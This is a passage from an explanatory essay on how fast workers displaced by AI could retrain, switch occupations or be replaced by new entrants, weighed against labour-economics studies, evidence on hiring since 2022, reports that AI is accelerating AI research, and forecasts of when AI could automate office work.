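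People who lose their jobs when unemployment is high tend to lose more earnings over their lifetimes. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) estimated these losses for American men after mass layoffs. Men laid off when unemployment was below 6% lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their earlier earnings, compared with 2.8 years for men laid off when it was above 8%. If AI displaced workers in many occupations at once, their losses would probably be closer to 2.8 years of earnings.

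Retraining slowly recovers some of this. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (2005) estimated that a year of community college raised displaced workers' long-term earnings by about 9% for men and 13% for women. If the year costs half a year's pay in fees and lost earnings, a man needs about five and a half years to recover it and a woman nearly four. Even without the year of study, both periods are longer than the 35 months of the slow case.

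Randomised trials of job training have had mixed results. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (Fortson et al., 2017) found that access to training under the main American programme had not raised earnings within 30 months. But *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz et al., 2022) reported earnings gains of 12% to 34% from programmes that train people for well-paid jobs in particular industries. Those programmes screened applicants first, so they might do less for people chosen at random, or for thousands competing for the same few jobs.

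Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) examines an American programme for workers displaced by foreign trade. Those who qualified gave up about $10,000 while they trained, but over ten years they earned about $50,000 more than similar workers who did not qualify. Their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end of the decade. They still came out well ahead because they had several good years before then, which a faster competitor might not have allowed.

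In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) used records of 1.6 million spells of American job training between 2012 and 2023. Workers from occupations exposed to AI gained from training, though about 25% less than workers from less exposed ones. Exposed workers who trained for occupations that use AI heavily gained, on average, 29% less than those who chose more general training. Most of the study period came before today's AI, and the gains were concentrated in recent years, when employers were short of workers.

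### Change by generations

A workforce can also change without anyone switching occupation, if young people choose different work from the people who are retiring. This is closer to what happened to the finches on Daphne, where the average beak changed without any individual bird's beak changing.

Much of the movement of labour between industries seems to happen as new generations enter the growing ones. *Structural Transformation by Cohort* (Hobijn, Schoellman and Vindas) attributed more than half of the movement between sectors, as countries develop, to this process. *Technological Transitions with Skill Heterogeneity Across Generations* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2020) found that when recent technologies favoured cognitive skills, employment in cognitive work responded strongly among the young but not among the old. It concluded that such transitions are slow because older workers'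 skills do not transfer easily, so most of the change has to wait for younger people who can still choose what to learn.

If careers last 40 years, about one worker in 40 retires each year and a new one takes their place. Even if every newcomer chose the new kind of work, entry alone would need 12 years to move 30% of the workforce:

30% / (1/40 per year) = 12 years

If only half of the newcomers did so, it would take 24 years. If 2% of workers still in the old work also switched each year, 30% of the workforce would have moved after about seven years. That is still more than twice the time available in the slow case for a job 32 times beyond AI's horizon.

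### New work and slow adoption

People also create new kinds of work. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin, Salomons and Seegmiller, 2024) estimated that about 60% of American employment in 2018 was in kinds of jobs that had appeared since 1940. That change took 78 years, so it doesn't prove that new work always appears in time. Steadily replacing about 1.2% of jobs a year would produce the same total, and at that rate new kinds of work would take about 30 years to employ 30% of the workforce.

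New work could appear faster if AI gives people more to do, but that work would help them only while AI cannot learn it. Autor and colleagues found that new work tends to emerge where innovations add to what workers can produce, and less where they automate workers' tasks. They also found that automation reduced demand for labour more in the past four decades than in the four before.

An employer can sometimes move people quickly. IKEA introduced a chatbot in 2021 that was handling about 47% of customer enquiries within two years (Wong, 2026, *The Skill Content of AI*). The company retrained 8,500 call-centre workers as remote interior design consultants, and the new service brought in roughly €1.3 billion. The workers kept the same employer and already knew its customers, which probably made the move cheaper than a two-year course. Wong expects design consulting to remain human work because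 it draws on personal experience that no training data contains, but if that is wrong, the consultants' new niche will also be temporary.

Companies may also take years to use what AI can already do. Factories adopted electric motors slowly, partly because they needed new layouts to get the full benefit. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David reported that motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and took about two more decades to reach half. If employers took two years to start using AI for a job it could already do, the uncontested period would grow from 35 to 59 months in the slow case, and from 20 to 44 in the fast one. The bookkeeper would still not recover the whole cost, but someone who took a six-month course easily could.

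This kind of delay helps people in old jobs as well as those moving to new ones, but it depends on competitors being slow too. A new company with no old procedures to replace can build its work around AI from the start, and AI can help other companies reorganise.

### The evidence since 2022

So far, the clearest changes are in hiring, especially of young people. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but it did not find widespread displacement across the workforce. In France, the Banque de France (October 2026) reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total employment.

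Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to a November 2026 report by Head Topics. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that a weak job market was hurting young people generally.

Older workers seem to have fared better, at least early on. Wong cites two studies that found almost no effect on the earnings of senior workers in occupations exposed to AI up to 2024, while early-career hiring shrank. Garicano points out that such results are puzzling, because in studies of AI assistants inside companies, the least experienced customer-support agents improved the most. Both findings can be true, since AI can make each beginner more productive while allowing a company to hire fewer of them.

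A fall in hiring does not show whether people have moved successfully into other work. If an occupation that used to take 50 of every 100 graduates now takes 40, the other ten might be nurses on the same pay, café staff on half of it, or unemployed. The hiring figures would be the same in all three cases, but only the nurses would have found a new niche. Young people usually lead a generational change, so a drop in their hiring could be the first sign of either a successful shift or a lost livelihood. To tell which, researchers have to follow the individuals and record what they do and earn next.

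Freelancers provide some evidence of this kind, because online platforms record which jobs they apply for. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) found that after ChatGPT's release, Upwork freelancers in the most affected occupations got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less. A good reputation did not protect them. *Strategic Responses to Technological Change* (Yiu, Seamans and colleagues, 2024) found that freelancers also applied for fewer jobs, and for a different mix of them. That looks like a niche shift in progress, as when the bluegills left the weeds, but the applications do not show whether the new jobs paid as well.

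Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, estimated which workers could move to other work if they had to. They scored occupations on features such as workers' savings, age, transferable skills and local job opportunities. Of the roughly 37 million people in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI, about 26 million were in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt. About 6 million people had both high exposure and low capacity, many of them in clerical and administrative jobs.

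This is encouraging for exposed professionals, who tend to have savings to live on while they retrain. But the scores measure how well they could change jobs, not whether other jobs will be available. A lawyer's skills might transfer to several other office jobs, but AI could compete for all of them at about the same time.

### If AI speeds up its own development

The slow and fast cases assume that the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, but the doublings could speed up if AI helps to build better AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of whether this is happening. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined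 tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the earlier period as March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

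If doubling times shortened in proportion, the fast case's 20 months would become ten. At the extremes of METR's range, they would become 18 or seven. This conversion is rough because METR based its estimate on an index of many benchmarks, not on time horizons, and because the four-month figure may already include some of the acceleration.

The pace might also keep rising. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must be helping researchers far more than a doubling in the pace of progress suggests. Progress comes from better methods as well as more computing power, so if computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, the rate of improvement rises only with the square root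 of labour productivity, so labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about 12.

If better AI then speeds up researchers further, the acceleration could compound. Cotra's calculation depends on a simple model and on how much experiments matter compared with labour. But Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

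### From months to decades

Forecasts of when AI could do nearly all office work vary widely. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development. The forecasters moved their dates forward mainly because of METR's assessment. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events.

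The table shows what these speeds would allow, counting from December 2026. The first three rows cover a single job 32 times beyond AI's horizon, and the others cover nearly all office work. The last column assumes that every newcomer chooses other work and that nobody switches mid-career.

| Expected speed | Time available | Does a two-year course finish in time? | Workforce moved by entry alone |
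|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every seven months | 35 months | Yes, with 11 months left | 7% |
| Doubling every four months | 20 months | No | 4% |
| Doubling every two months | 10 months | No | 2% |
| Lifland and colleagues, 35–65% chance | under 13 months | No | under 3% |
| Median superforecaster, 2047 | about 20 years | Yes | about half |
| Median expert, 2050 | about 23 years | Yes | nearly 60% |

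On the panel's dates, a person could retrain several times, and much of the shift could happen as a new generation enters different occupations. But those dates are for the last occupation in which AI overtakes people. It could overtake them in most office jobs years before it outperforms the best people in every job.

Recent experience favours the faster forecasts. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters were among those who underestimated it most, and AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months generally took between six and 18 months. Eighteen months is a short record for judging a forecast about the 2040s, but the panel also answered in April and May, before METR published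 its assessment of Anthropic.
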